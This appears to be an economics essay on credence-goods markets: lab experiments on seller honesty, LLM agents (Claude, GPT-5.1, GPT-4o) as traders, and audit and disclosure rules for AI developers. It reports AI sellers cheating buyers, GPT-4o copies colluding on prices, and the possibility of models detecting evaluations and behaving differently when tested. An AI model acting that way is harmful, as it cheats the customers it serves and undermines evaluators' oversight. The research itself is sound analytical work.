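The new experiment had 128 subjects, 64 of them sellers. This time the computer set the prices, choosing among (4, 8), (5, 8), (6, 8) and (7, 8), and in half of the sessions also (3, 8). The researchers set aside the first four rounds to allow for learning. In the other 12 rounds, 56 sellers behaved consistently, meaning they never switched towards a quality when it became less profitable. Three of these sellers had met too few willing buyers to be classified, which left 53.

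| Type of seller | Gave up money for it | Only when it was free | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency-loving | 13 | 13 | 26 | 49% |
| Inequality-averse | 10 | 3 | 13 | 24.5% |
| Spiteful | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5.7% |
| Inequality-loving | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.8% |
| Selfish, with none of these leanings | – | – | 9 | 17% |

The standard theory assumes that sellers maximize their own profit and serve the buyer well when their profit is the same either way. This describes the 13 efficiency-loving sellers who helped buyers only when it cost them nothing, and they made up less than a quarter of the sample.

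The strongest evidence comes from the 23 sellers who gave up money. The efficiency-loving among them earned 2.37 per sale and the inequality-averse 2.22, against 2.48 for everyone else. The other classifications are less certain because they depend on choices that did not affect the seller's earnings. A selfish seller who always chose the same quality out of habit would look inequality-averse or inequality-loving. In all, 30 of the 53 sellers chose the more profitable option whenever profits differed, so they could all be selfish. They include the three classified as spiteful, and no seller in the experiment gave up money out of spite.

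### Equal mark-ups still helped

The same data partly support the theory. At (4, 8), sellers undertreated 10 per cent of buyers with major problems in one version of the experiment and 24 per cent in the other. At (5, 8), they undertreated 74 and 78 per cent. One extra point of profit was enough to change most sellers' behaviour, so prices matter a great deal even among people with social preferences.

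The problem at (4, 8) was overtreatment, which affected 33 per cent of buyers with minor problems in one version and 53 per cent in the other. Dulleck and colleagues had also found overtreatment in their first experiment, where the few sellers with equal mark-ups overtreated 40 per cent of the time.

Undertreatment wastes 6 points and overtreatment wastes 4. Kerschbamer and colleagues do not add up these losses, but their figures imply that at the equal mark-up prices of (4, 8), mistreatment wasted between 1.0 and 1.8 of the 6 points that an average sale could create. At (6, 8), the prices sellers chose for themselves, it wasted between 2.3 and 2.8. Equal mark-ups therefore reduced the waste but did not eliminate it. Sellers' motives explain the remaining waste, but they do not fully explain why sellers avoided equal mark-ups.

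Part of the answer may be that a few bad sellers are enough to scare buyers away from the predicted prices. At (6, 10) honest service leaves the buyer with an average of 2, only 0.4 more than staying out. A seller who always provides the wrong quality leaves him with −3. If more than 8 per cent of sellers are like that, he should not enter. In the sample of 53, the spiteful and inequality-loving sellers would all behave that way at (6, 10), and together they make up 9.4 per cent. The buyer could then expect 1.53, even if everybody else served him perfectly. (This calculation applies the published classification to prices at which nobody tested these sellers.)

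A seller could solve that problem by charging (5, 9), which gives the buyer more room for bad luck and still earns her 3. But buyers would have to understand that a seller who charges 9 for the high quality is safer than one who charges 8. Many did not, since they kept accepting (6, 8) and similar offers at a loss. Suppose half of all buyers accept (6, 8), in line with the average rate of trade in the verified market. A seller who then always provides the low quality earns 2.8 a round, while (4, 8) can never earn her more than 2. Ordinary greed and trusting buyers could therefore produce much of the bad pricing even if no seller were spiteful or envious.

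### Whether the seller is ahead of the buyer

In the test at (4, 8), properly serving a buyer with a minor problem is awkward for an inequality-averse seller because he makes three times as much as she does. At other equal-mark-up prices, her aversion to inequality may have the opposite effect. Neither paper works through the two most important cases, the price a lone seller should charge, (6, 10), and the price under competition, (3, 7), but the definitions are enough to do so.

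| Prices | Buyer's problem | She provides the right quality | She provides the wrong quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 10) | Minor | seller 4, buyer 4 | seller 4, buyer 0 |
| (6, 10) | Major | seller 4, buyer 0 | seller 4, buyer −6 |
| (3, 7) | Minor | seller 1, buyer 7 | seller 1, buyer 3 |
| (3, 7) | Major | seller 1, buyer 3 | seller 1, buyer −3 |

At (6, 10), the inequality-averse seller provides the right quality. When the problem is minor, the right quality gives her and the buyer equal payoffs. When it is major, she is ahead either way, but the right quality narrows the gap. At (3, 7), she is behind when the problem is minor, so she overtreats the buyer to reduce his lead. When the problem is major, the right quality leaves her 2 points behind and the wrong quality puts her 4 points ahead, so she will undertreat him only if being a point behind bothers her more than twice as much as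 being a point ahead.

Of the 53 sellers, 39 (74 per cent) would therefore serve the buyer properly at (6, 10), but only the 26 efficiency-loving ones (49 per cent) could be relied on to do so at (3, 7). The nine purely selfish sellers might do anything in either case. The first experiment offers some support. In the verified markets, overtreatment rose from 5 per cent with one anonymous seller to 13 per cent with four, and to 19 per cent when buyers could also recognise them. But sellers posted different prices under competition, so envy may not be the only cause.

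If each point is worth $10,000, the developer that sold a system to a clinic for $60,000 or $100,000 was like the seller at (6, 10). It earned $40,000 whichever safety work it did, and the clinic gained at most $40,000. A profitable developer with few rivals would be in this position. It would have no reason to mistreat the clinic out of a dislike of inequality, and only sellers in the small spiteful and inequality-loving groups would do so. In a price war, the developer would be closer to the seller at (3, 7), earning $10,000 while the clinic gained $30,000 or $70,000.

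Fixed costs make a developer's position less clear, because it may make a large profit on each extra client and still lose money overall after paying for research. Its managers may also not know what the client gains from the system, whereas the students could work out the buyer's payoff exactly. At (3, 7), the likely result is overtreatment, which wastes money but is not the main worry about AI.

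### Sellers who can afford to care

*Inefficiency and Regulation in Credence Goods Markets with Altruistic Experts* (Farukh, Kerkhof and Loebbing, 2020) also suggests that thin profits are bad for quality, but it uses a different model. Every seller cares about her buyers, but less so when her own income is low, and she does not compare herself with them. The model has no verification or liability, so buyers are protected only by the seller's concern for them.

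The seller raises quality until

*W*′(*y*) × *c*′(*a*) = *v*′(*a*).

Here *a* is quality, *c*′ is the cost of a little more of it, *v*′ is what the improvement is worth to the buyer, and *W*′ is the weight the seller puts on her own money when her income is *y*. That weight falls as she gets richer but always stays above 1. If it is 4, she spends another dollar on quality only if the buyer gains at least four dollars from it. If a higher income lowers the weight to 2, she makes every improvement that gives the buyer at least two dollars per dollar spent. Efficiency would require every improvement that gives the buyer more than one, so she gets closer to it as her income rises but never reaches it.

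The paper's main result depends on each seller having many buyers. When one buyer pays more, the seller is richer and treats all her buyers better. No buyer considers the benefit to the others, so they all offer too little. A legal minimum price can make both buyers and sellers better off. But if new sellers are free to enter, the higher price attracts them until profits disappear, and buyers pay more for no improvement. Farukh and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of sellers as well.

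Their evidence for the central assumption comes from German household data on charitable giving, in which an extra 100 euros of net income raised the probability of donating by 2.4 percentage points and the amount by 13 euros. They also cite an experiment by Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in which fixed prices led to higher quality than price competition. But giving to charity is quite different from doing careful work for a paying client, and in the markets of Dulleck and colleagues, competition lowered profits without increasing the overall rate of undertreatment. This evidence is a reason to worry about safety work during a price war, but hardly enough to justify a cap on the number of AI developers, which would also protect existing firms from competition.

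### Students, mechanics and doctors

These results may reveal little about real markets, because the stakes were a few euros, the sellers were students, and nobody's career depended on the outcome. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews several studies of real experts, with mixed results. Professional car mechanics who played the game in a laboratory were more likely than other subjects to provide unnecessary services, perhaps because of habits from their work. Physicians in another experiment were not driven by money alone, although they differed widely in how much they cared about patients. Medical students were kinder to patients than other students were. So sellers who are not students also seem to differ from one another, but probably not in the same proportions as in the sample of 53.

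The typical fraud also differs. It was undertreatment in the laboratory but is often overtreatment in medicine. In one field experiment in the review, a patient who needed no dental work visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. Dulleck and colleagues give three possible reasons. Doctors often do not set their own prices, insurers pay many of the bills, and a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis may overtreat for fear of a lawsuit. The sellers in their experiment always knew what the buyer needed. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) later studied sellers who are unsure, in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment*. AI developers are often unsure too, so the assumption that sellers know what buyers need matters more here than the age of the subjects.

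Dulleck and colleagues also mention two explanations that do not involve sellers' preferences. First, an undertreated buyer loses money outright, while an overcharged or overtreated one usually just gains less, and people may stay away from markets where they can lose. Second, undertreatment is the only fraud that the buyer can detect, and he may be reacting to the insult as much as to the loss. Both could explain why liability attracted so many more buyers. The researchers see these explanations as adding to their own, not replacing it, which seems right because neither explains why a seller would overtreat a buyer when she gains nothing by it.

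The comparison between the two rules also somewhat favored liability, because liability in the laboratory made undertreatment impossible and so removed the largest source of loss by design. Under actual liability, a seller can undertreat the buyer and pays later, if the buyer can prove it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer judge liability to be robust to every kind of seller, but they also discuss a 2014 model by Fong and colleagues in which buyers may refuse treatment after hearing the diagnosis. In that model, verification sometimes does better than liability, depending on which problems are common and how much a solution is worth.

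Independent replications would help, particularly of the classification. The second experiment repeated one result of the first with new subjects: although the computer set the prices, only 54 to 58 per cent of buyers traded, and sellers undertreated about half of those with major problems. But the same three researchers ran both experiments, and the three spiteful sellers are too few to show how common spite is elsewhere.

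### What a firm might prefer

When the seller is a company developing AI, "social preferences" could refer to the attitudes of the people in charge or to commitments in the firm's charter or contracts. A founder who thinks safety matters may approve a test that does not pay for itself, much as an efficiency-loving student gave up a point. Formal commitments may continue to affect the firm's decisions after the founder has left. It is harder to imagine a board that is spiteful towards clients than one that is indifferent to them. An indifferent firm that faces equal mark-ups has no reason to resist other demands on its engineers' time.

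The employees who do the work may face different incentives from the firm. Suppose a developer earns the same $40,000 from light and extensive safety work. Its testing team may still miss a deadline or lose a bonus by running the extensive tests. The company then has no financial reason to prefer either, but the people who decide how thorough to be have a reason to undertreat. None of the experiments described here included employees, so they cannot show how large this effect is.

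Kerschbamer and colleagues recommend choosing the right sellers as well as the right rules. An efficiency-loving seller stays honest even when her mark-ups are slightly uneven. At (6, 9), she would give up 1 point of profit to raise the buyer's payoff by 7. Choosing such a seller would help buyers who don't know her costs well enough to recognise equal mark-ups. The researchers suggest that a record of volunteer work could be a sign of good character in doctors and other experts. A client might look for a similar sign in a developer, such as a release it delayed for safety reasons even though the delay was expensive.

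Such signs are useful only if they are costly for careless firms to imitate. Honest sellers can even make buyers worse off. In the model by Fong and colleagues, buyers who know that some sellers are honest become more willing to accept any seller's advice, so dishonest sellers can raise their prices and profit more from cheating.

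## Markets in which AI models are the sellers

A buyer can only guess at a seller's attitude toward him. But some sellers now have an AI model work out what the customer needs and quote a price, and someone could check the model's written instructions. Economists have begun to test whether being able to check them makes a credence market work better.

The preferences in such a market come from several places. A developer trains the model and so influences how it behaves before anyone gives it a task. A seller, such as a garage owner who uses the model to advise customers, has her own attitude to those customers and also gives the model an objective, such as earning as much as possible. These preferences can easily differ. A garage owner who is fond of her customers may leave a profit-maximising objective in place because it came with the software. A developer may want its models to deal honestly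 but have no say in what the garage tells them to do. Even when a developer uses a model to sell its own systems, the model's objective may not match what the managers want.

### Claude as both buyer and seller

Erlei used the market with four sellers and four buyers, kept the usual costs and values, and ran it for a single round. All eight traders were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. The market had either no rule, a verification rule or a liability rule. Erlei prompted the sellers to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the total payoff of both, or gave them no objective. Each of the 12 combinations of market condition and prompt ran 40 times.

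The table shows the prices that the sellers posted for low and high quality:

| Seller's objective | No rule | Verification | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | (4, 5) | (4, 7) | (5, 7) |
| Own payoff | (5, 8) | (5, 5) | (4, 7) |
| Fairness | (6, 8) | (5, 5) | (4, 8) |
| Total payoff | (4, 8) | (4, 8) | (4, 8) |
| **Buyers who traded** | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In the 320 markets without liability, not one buyer approached a seller. In the 160 markets with liability, every buyer did.

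Most of the refusals to buy made sense. At prices of (5, 8) without any rule, a buyer who expects low quality at the high price would lose 3 on average by buying, but keep 1.6 by staying out. Sellers had to decide in advance how they would serve each buyer, so Erlei could see how they would have treated the buyers who stayed out. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff would have cheated, and so would most of those given no objective.

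The exception is the seller that maximised the total payoff under verification. It posted equal-mark-up prices and would have given every buyer the right quality, earning each buyer 4 on average. The buyers could not see its objective and stayed away. Equal mark-ups reassure only buyers who believe that an indifferent seller will be honest, and these buyers apparently did not believe that.

Liability brought everyone into the market, but the sellers' objective still affected who gained. Sellers told to care about fairness charged the honest price 98 per cent of the time, and the four buyers together earned 15.7 of the available 24. Sellers told to maximise the total overcharged 92 per cent of the time, which left the buyers with 8.6. Overcharging was consistent with their instructions because it does not change the total. A model described as "efficiency-loving" can therefore be expected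 to provide the right service, but it may still overcharge for it.

### People do better than the models

Erlei also ran the market with people, recruiting about 300 sellers and 300 buyers online in the United States. Everyone traded once under each rule. Efficiency was 0.61 with no rule, 0.65 with verification and 0.84 with liability.

These figures are shares of the largest income the group could have earned, including what buyers earn by staying out. A market with no trade would score about 0.27, so the figures are not comparable with the percentages from the 2011 experiment, which start from zero when nobody trades. The ranking of the rules is still similar. Liability helped a great deal, while the difference between verification and no rule was not statistically significant. About 65 per cent of buyers entered the market both with verification and with no rule.

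The AI sellers' prices were much closer to the theory's predictions than the students' prices in 2011. About half of the price pairs with verification had equal mark-ups, mostly (2, 6), (3, 7) and (4, 8). But the same pairs were almost as common without verification, where they do nothing to keep a seller honest. Many sellers may have added the same amount to each cost because it was easy or seemed fair.

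Most sellers were also honest without verification, so verification had less fraud to prevent. Under each of the three rules, about 30 per cent of sellers planned to cheat at least one buyer.

### Equal mark-ups did not make Claude honest

In the next experiment, human buyers faced Claude sellers whose only objective was to maximise the payoff of the person they represented. Some of these sellers received 300 records of buyers' choices from the human market. Sellers with these records posted (4, 8) under verification, and 67 per cent of buyers approached them, about the same share as approached human sellers.

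Claude then gave every buyer the low quality. It earned 2 per sale whichever quality it chose, so it gained nothing by leaving the major problems unsolved. A buyer who entered could expect to earn only 1, less than by staying out, and efficiency was 0.43.

This breaks the premise that a seller who earns the same either way will serve the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer relied on slight guilt to keep such a seller honest, but a seller told that only profit matters has no reason to act on guilt. Claude's behaviour looks more like a preference for the cheaper option when profits are equal than like spite, since a spiteful seller would also have overtreated buyers with minor problems. One more sentence in the prompt, telling the model to serve the buyer when profits are equal, might have solved the problem, but none of Erlei's four objectives included such an instruction.

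In most versions of the experiment, AI sellers nevertheless earned significantly more than human sellers did, while buyers usually earned less. A seller who cares only about her own income could therefore have reason to use a model that makes the market less efficient.

### When sellers choose the objective

Erlei then let about 300 human sellers decide whether to delegate their prices and services to Claude. In one version, Claude always maximised the seller's payoff. In the other, sellers who delegated could choose among the four objectives.

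A large majority delegated in both versions, and being able to choose the objective raised the share by 6 to 9 percentage points. The two most popular objectives were the seller's own payoff and the total payoff. Another 20 per cent of those who delegated chose fairness, so a small majority picked an objective that took the buyer into account. Their choices hardly varied with the market's rules.

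The sellers did not know that buyers might see the objective, so their choices were not attempts to attract customers. This makes the choices better evidence of the sellers' preferences, but it also means they do not show what sellers would choose under a disclosure rule.

A separate group of 610 buyers then chose among these sellers. Every buyer saw the prices and whether each seller had delegated, but only half saw the objectives. Efficiency was as follows:

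| | No rule | Verification | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller chose the objective, buyers saw it | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Seller chose the objective, buyers did not see it | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Model always maximised seller's payoff, buyers saw this | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Model always maximised seller's payoff, buyers did not see this | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

Without liability, efficiency was significantly higher when sellers chose the objective and buyers could see it than in any other version. Under liability, none of the differences was significant. Adding verification to disclosure did not raise efficiency, which was 0.72 with both and 0.74 with disclosure alone.

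Disclosure worked mainly by changing which sellers the buyers chose. When the sellers' objectives were made visible, the share of buyers choosing a self-interested model fell from 53 to 11 per cent, and the share choosing one that maximised the total payoff rose from 20 to 58 per cent. In the market without rules, a self-interested Claude posted prices of (3, 5), while a Claude that maximised the total payoff posted (4, 8). The self-interested Claude had lower prices, but it provided low quality and charged 5, so the buyer made nothing on average. The other Claude solved the buyer's problem and left him with between 2 and 4, depending on how often it overcharged.

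Disclosure did not help when every model had the same selfish objective, because buyers had no better seller to choose. It did make buyers more cautious. In the market without rules, the share who approached any seller fell from 70 to 56 per cent, which protected some of them from a bad deal.

Sellers would not always disclose their objectives voluntarily. Under verification, sellers earned an average of 1.5 each when they chose the objective and buyers could see it, and 1.0 or less in the other versions. Without any rule, they earned 1.9 with a hidden selfish objective and 1.5 with a visible one of their choice. The experimenter also guaranteed that the disclosed objectives were true. Erlei points out that without such a guarantee, every seller would claim to care about the buyer, and buyers would learn nothing from the claim.

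### The same market with GPT-5.1

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may trade differently. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeats the simulations with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. It again uses models on both sides and the same three rules and four objectives. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1 too.

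In 600 single-round markets, liability again led every buyer to take part. Without any rule, buyers traded only with sellers that maximised the total payoff. Under verification, they traded with those sellers and with sellers that had no objective.

The buyers seemed to respond to price levels and ignore mark-ups. Under verification, self-interested sellers posted average prices of (5, 9), which have equal mark-ups and would give an honestly served buyer a payoff of 3, but no buyer accepted. Sellers with no objective posted average prices of (4, 7), which reward undertreatment and leave the buyer with a payoff of 1, and every buyer accepted. Claude sellers with no objective had also posted (4, 7) under verification, but no Claude buyer had accepted. A rule that protects buyers who use one model may therefore do little for buyers who use another.

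Objectives that included buyers' welfare led to a different problem, because sellers priced below cost. Under verification, the GPT-5.1 sellers that maximised the total payoff charged an average of 3 for high quality, which cost them 6 to provide. Buyers did well, but no firm could sustain such losses for long.

Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets, 15 for each condition. They left out liability because it had already produced full trade. They gave each model its own past prices, choices and payoffs. In half the conditions, buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before.

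With repetition, more buyers entered the market because sellers cut their prices. Under verification, between 89 and nearly 100 per cent of buyers traded with sellers that had a selfish objective or no objective. But those sellers gave low quality to at least 97 per cent of the buyers with major problems. They charged just under 3 on average, a price at which even a buyer who expects low quality should enter. The outcome under verification was roughly what theory predicts for a market without any rule.

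The lowest efficiency under verification was 9 per cent, on a scale where a market without trade scores zero. It occurred when sellers had no objective and buyers could not recognise them. Almost every buyer in those markets traded, and the sellers left every major problem unsolved. If half of the problems had been major, as in the design, that behaviour would have given an efficiency of about 32 per cent. The average incomes imply that about 60 per cent were major, so some of the poor result was due to chance in the draw of problems.

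The same arithmetic suggests that reputation may have helped less than it appeared to. When buyers could recognise these sellers, efficiency rose to 50 per cent, but undertreatment fell only from 100 to 99 per cent. Most of the efficiency gain arose because a smaller share of the problems in those markets, about 42 per cent, happened to be major.

The sellers' objective made a much larger difference. With verification but no reputation, efficiency was 75 per cent when sellers had the fairness objective and 95 per cent when they maximised the total payoff. Sellers with the fairness objective almost never undertreated buyers, but they overtreated 39 per cent of those with minor problems, as inequality-averse people might when the buyer has the higher payoff.

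Verification did not make selfish models honest, but it helped these kinder, honest sellers cover their costs. Those that maximised the total lost 0.8 per round without it and earned 0.3 with it, while the fairness sellers went from about zero to 0.9.

### Checking the objective instead of the work

These results suggest that an auditor could verify the seller's objective instead of the service provided. Disclosure raised efficiency from 0.52 to 0.74 in the market without rules, while verifying the service raised it only from 0.61 to 0.65 in the human market. The comparison is rough because these are separate experiments with different sellers, but it favours disclosure by a wide margin.

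Suppose the clinic's supplier uses a model to decide whether the clinic needs light or extensive safety work. An auditor could check the model's instructions instead of which tests the supplier ran, confirming that the model is instructed to find the best service for the clinic, not to earn the most from it. One check could cover all of the supplier's clients, and the clinic would not need to know what each kind of work costs. The check would also help determine which kind the supplier chooses when both are equally profitable.

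But a prompt is easy to change, and the supplier could restore the selfish objective as soon as the auditor left. The auditor would need a way to confirm that the approved instructions were still in use and to see any other instructions that worked against them. A model told to serve the clinic may still recommend too much if a sales manager sets its price list or gives it a revenue target.

The objective a seller is given may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. Under verification, Claude sellers told to care only about fairness posted prices of (5, 5), at which high quality loses money, and then undertreated about half of the buyers with major problems. Erlei also found that small changes in wording could alter the prices a model set but mostly did not affect its choice of service.

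A bigger difference between these experiments and the safety of AI systems is who makes the decisions. In the experiments, the model decides how to serve each buyer, but at a developer, managers decide how much to spend on testing the underlying model. Reading the sales model's objective would reveal nothing about that decision. Disclosure of the objective is therefore most relevant where a model chooses the safeguards for a particular client.

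### Measuring preferences in games

One response to doubts about written objectives is to infer a model's preferences from what it does. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose that evaluators have a model play the games economists use to study people, such as dividing money or deciding whether to repay a partner's trust. The evaluator varies the payoffs, estimates how the model weighs its own gain against others', and compares the result with that of human players. A developer could then retrain the model towards a chosen set of preferences. If the retrained model also behaved well in new situations, an accredited evaluator could certify it without publishing its code or training data.

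Chen and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It played trust games, ultimatum games (in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it) and prisoner's dilemmas in 50 sessions of 18 scenarios each. They estimated its "guilt", meaning its dislike of being ahead of the other player, at 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people. Its dislike of being behind was close to the human level. They describe such models as "nice but naïve" because the models cooperate readily and give little attention to the payoffs.

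One could use estimates like these to predict how a model would treat a buyer. In the usual formula, a player who is ahead values an outcome at her own payoff minus her guilt value times her lead over the other player. Suppose a seller charges 8 for everything and meets a buyer with a major problem. If she undertreats him, she gets 6 and he loses 8, so her lead is 14. If she treats him properly, each gets 2. On guilt alone, a seller with the human value of 0.24 rates undertreatment at 2.6 and proper treatment at 2, so she undertreats him. A seller with GPT-4o's value of 0.67 rates undertreatment at −3.4, so she treats him properly.

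Nobody has shown that GPT-4o would behave this way in a credence market. Erlei tried GPT-4o as a trader but chose Claude because GPT-4o had trouble following the game and made inconsistent choices. Claude understood the game and mostly cheated when given no objective. Erlei's prompt told it to find a strategy and plan ahead, which may have encouraged it to compete, so the cheating need not mean that Claude was less kind than GPT-4o. Still, a model's high guilt score in one set of games is weak evidence that it would sell honestly in another.

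The two lines of research also differ on how much prompts change a model's behaviour. One-sentence objectives greatly changed how Claude and GPT-5.1 treated buyers, but Chen and colleagues report that similar instructions changed GPT-4o's behaviour only modestly. Retraining changed it more. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples generated from two explicit sets of preferences, one purely selfish and one that also gave weight to the "Kantian" question of what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Each set produced a distinct and lasting pattern of choices. If that holds for other models, a certificate based on training would be harder to undo than one based on a prompt.

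Some of the effects carried over to tasks outside the games. Chen and colleagues report that Kantian training raised GPT-4o's score for resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards from 0.22 to 0.84. Its accuracy on part of a test for social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97, but its tendency to state falsehoods did not change. Good preferences towards other players evidently do not guarantee every kind of safety a buyer might want.

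A model's cooperation with one party can also harm another. In a pricing simulation, two copies of the ordinary GPT-4o acted as rival sellers under instructions not to undermine profits. They cooperated with each other, and their prices gradually rose to the monopoly level and sometimes above it. The Kantian version resisted stable collusion. An evaluator who measured only how well a model treats its partner could therefore certify one that helps sellers at their customers' expense.

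For these reasons, Chen and colleagues would limit a certificate to a particular model version, prompt, set of tools and type of use, and require new tests when any of these changed. Among the games they list, the trust game is closest to a credence market, but it lacks the seller's private diagnosis. Certification of models that sell expert services should probably include a test in a market like Erlei's, with the prices and objectives the seller will use.

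A firm might also cheat by adding software that recognises the standard games and plays them fairly. Chen and colleagues would counter this by varying the payoffs and descriptions too widely for the firm to prepare for them all. They would also look for play that stays "fair" however the payoffs change, and would treat deliberate test detection like the devices carmakers have used to cheat on emissions tests. These measures may catch a crude trick, but they are less certain to catch a model that has learned by itself to behave differently when tested.

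## What a legal mandate adds to voluntary audits

If buyers would pay more for a model that an outsider has checked, a careful developer can voluntarily hire an auditor and show them the result. A legal mandate helps only where developers would buy too few audits or the wrong kind without one. According to a well-known argument in economics, sellers of good products reveal their quality without any law, so the case for a mandate depends on where that argument fails.

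### Why silence should be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that when sellers can prove quality for free, all but the worst will do so voluntarily. Suppose five developers sell models worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 to a buyer, and each can prove its model's worth for free. If all of them stay silent, the buyer pays the average, which is 6. The developers of the two best models would rather prove their worth and charge 8 and 10. The other three models are worth 4 on average, so the developer whose model is worth 6 proves its worth too. The last two are worth 3 on average, so the developer whose model is worth 4 does the same. Only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers can infer that its model is worth 2.

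In Akerlof's used-car market, owners of good cars withdrew because they could not prove their cars' quality. Audits let sellers of safe AI systems prove that their systems are safe, so sellers of unsafe ones can't pass them off as safe.

The argument requires that proof costs nothing, that sellers cannot lie, and that buyers notice which sellers stay silent and draw the right conclusion. An honest auditor prevents the lying, but the other two conditions are harder to meet.

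### An example in which a mandate adds nothing

The figures in this example are illustrative. A safe model costs 5 to supply and is worth 10 to a buyer. An unsafe one costs 2 and is worth 4. Half of all developers always build safe models, perhaps because their founders insist on it, and the other half build whatever earns more. Every developer charges what buyers expect its model to be worth.

Without audits, buyers cannot tell the models apart and pay 7 for either. A careful developer earns 2 on a sale and a careless one earns 5. The surplus (the model's value minus its cost) is 5 for a safe model and 2 for an unsafe one, or 3.5 on average.

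Suppose an audit costs *k* and reveals whether a model is safe. If the law makes every developer buy one, an unsafe model sells for only 4, so every developer builds safe models. The surplus becomes 5 − *k*, an improvement if *k* is below 1.5.

But the developers would have bought the audit without a mandate. It lets a careful developer charge 10 instead of 7, so buying it is profitable whenever its cost, *k*, is below 3. Once the careful developers have audits, buyers pay only 4 for a model without one. A careless developer then earns 2 if it stays careless and 5 − *k* if it builds safely and buys an audit, so it also switches whenever *k* is below 3.

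| Cost of an audit | Surplus without audits | Surplus if developers decide | Surplus under a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

The mandate is redundant in the first two rows and harmful in the third. In the second row, developers voluntarily buy audits that cost more than the value they create. A careful developer gains 3 in revenue from an audit, but its model was just as safe before, so the extra revenue is not new wealth. The only real improvement comes from the careless half of developers, who now create 3 more in value on each sale, or 1.5 averaged over all developers. A regulator therefore could not conclude that audits are worth their cost just because developers choose to buy them.

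A mandate therefore needs some further ground.

### Audit reports that few buyers read

Inattentive buyers can be a reason to mandate audits. Suppose an audit costs 1, but only 60 per cent of buyers read audit reports, and the rest pay the same price for every model. Careful developers still buy the audit, because they can charge 3 more to each buyer who reads it. Careless developers no longer switch to building safely and buying the audit. Switching would bring them 6 more from each attentive buyer, or 3.6 per sale on average, but it would cost 4 (3 for the safer model and 1 for the audit). The surplus falls to 3, less than with no audits at all, because careful developers are paying for audits that don't lead any developer to build more safely.

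Here a mandate does help, because it removes the saving that a developer could make by staying silent. A careless developer now has to pay for the audit whatever it builds, so building safely adds 3.6 to its revenue and 3 to its costs. It therefore builds safely, and the surplus rises to 4.

An audit mandate does not work if too few buyers read the reports. When only 40 per cent read them, safe work brings in 2.4 but costs 3. Careless developers then pay for the audit, publish the bad result and carry on as before, and the surplus drops to 2.5. The law would have to set a standard or a penalty, because buyers will not impose one.

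Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, build a fuller model around the same problem. It is a preprint that has not gone through peer review. Two developers each choose between an ordinary model and a more reliable one, which costs more and runs more slowly. The developer of a reliable model can buy truthful certification, but only some buyers understand it. The advantage that the average buyer sees in the reliable model is

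λ*v* − *ℓ*.

Here *v* is the value of the reliability, λ is the share of buyers who understand the certificate, and *ℓ* is the nuisance of a slower model, which all buyers notice.

Suppose reliability is worth 2 to a buyer, the delay lowers that value by 0.2, and a reliable model costs 0.5 more to supply. If only a fifth of buyers understand the certificate, and more spending on certification would not change that, buyers on average see an advantage of 0.2. This is less than the extra supply cost, so neither developer will build the reliable model, even if developing it were free. Every buyer who used it would nevertheless gain 1.3, after subtracting the loss from the delay and the extra supply cost. More than 35 per cent of buyers would have to understand the certificate before a developer could profit from reliability.

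Zhang and colleagues call this situation a "quality trap". They conclude that mandatory disclosure is a poor substitute for a minimum standard when few buyers can interpret the disclosures. A standard that bans the ordinary model is worthwhile if the gain of 1.3 per buyer exceeds what both developers spend developing the reliable one. But the ban takes a fast, cheap tool away from people who only want to brainstorm.

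These results depend on the share of buyers who understand the certificate, which Zhang and colleagues assume rather than measure. Their assumption may be too pessimistic. Shoppers can rely on a familiar safety mark on a toaster without understanding the electrical tests behind it, so a simple pass mark from a trusted auditor could reach many people who would never read a technical report.

### A certifier that reveals little

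A pass mark is useful only if some products fail. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Alessandro Lizzeri studied a certifier that has no rivals and chooses its fee and what to tell buyers. He found that it may earn the most by revealing almost nothing, perhaps only that a product meets some minimal standard.

The earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the certifier charges 1 and certifies every developer that pays, whether or not its model is safe. Buyers pay 7 for a certified model, because half of the certified models are safe. If they believe that only a developer with an unsafe model would go without a certificate, they pay 4 for an uncertified one. A careless developer earns 4 per sale with the certificate and 2 without it. A careful developer earns 1 per sale with it and would lose 1 without it. So every developer buys a certificate, the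 buyers learn nothing from it, and the certifier takes 1 from every sale.

Silence is bad news in this market too, but the conclusion that buyers draw from it only makes the certifier richer. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, though it does not have to. A law that merely told developers to obtain a certificate would guarantee such a certifier its customers. To improve on the voluntary market, a legislature would have to specify what the auditor examines and what buyers get to see. (Auditors may also have reasons of their own to go easy on a paying client.)

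### How competition squeezes a careful developer

So far, developers have charged the most buyers would pay. If they compete on price without audits, the price can fall to 5, the cost of a safe model. A careful developer then earns nothing on a sale, while a careless one earns 3 that it can spend on research. The careful developer must also pay for research, so it eventually has to leave the market or cut its safety work. If every careful developer does one or the other, only unsafe models remain and the surplus drops from 3.5 to 2.

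An audit can relieve this pressure. It costs 1, which raises the careful developer's cost to 6. If the developer charges 7 for an audited model, a buyer gains 3, which is more than he could gain from an unsafe model even if it sold at its cost of 2. So price competition alone does not justify a mandate if buyers value the safety and understand the audit.

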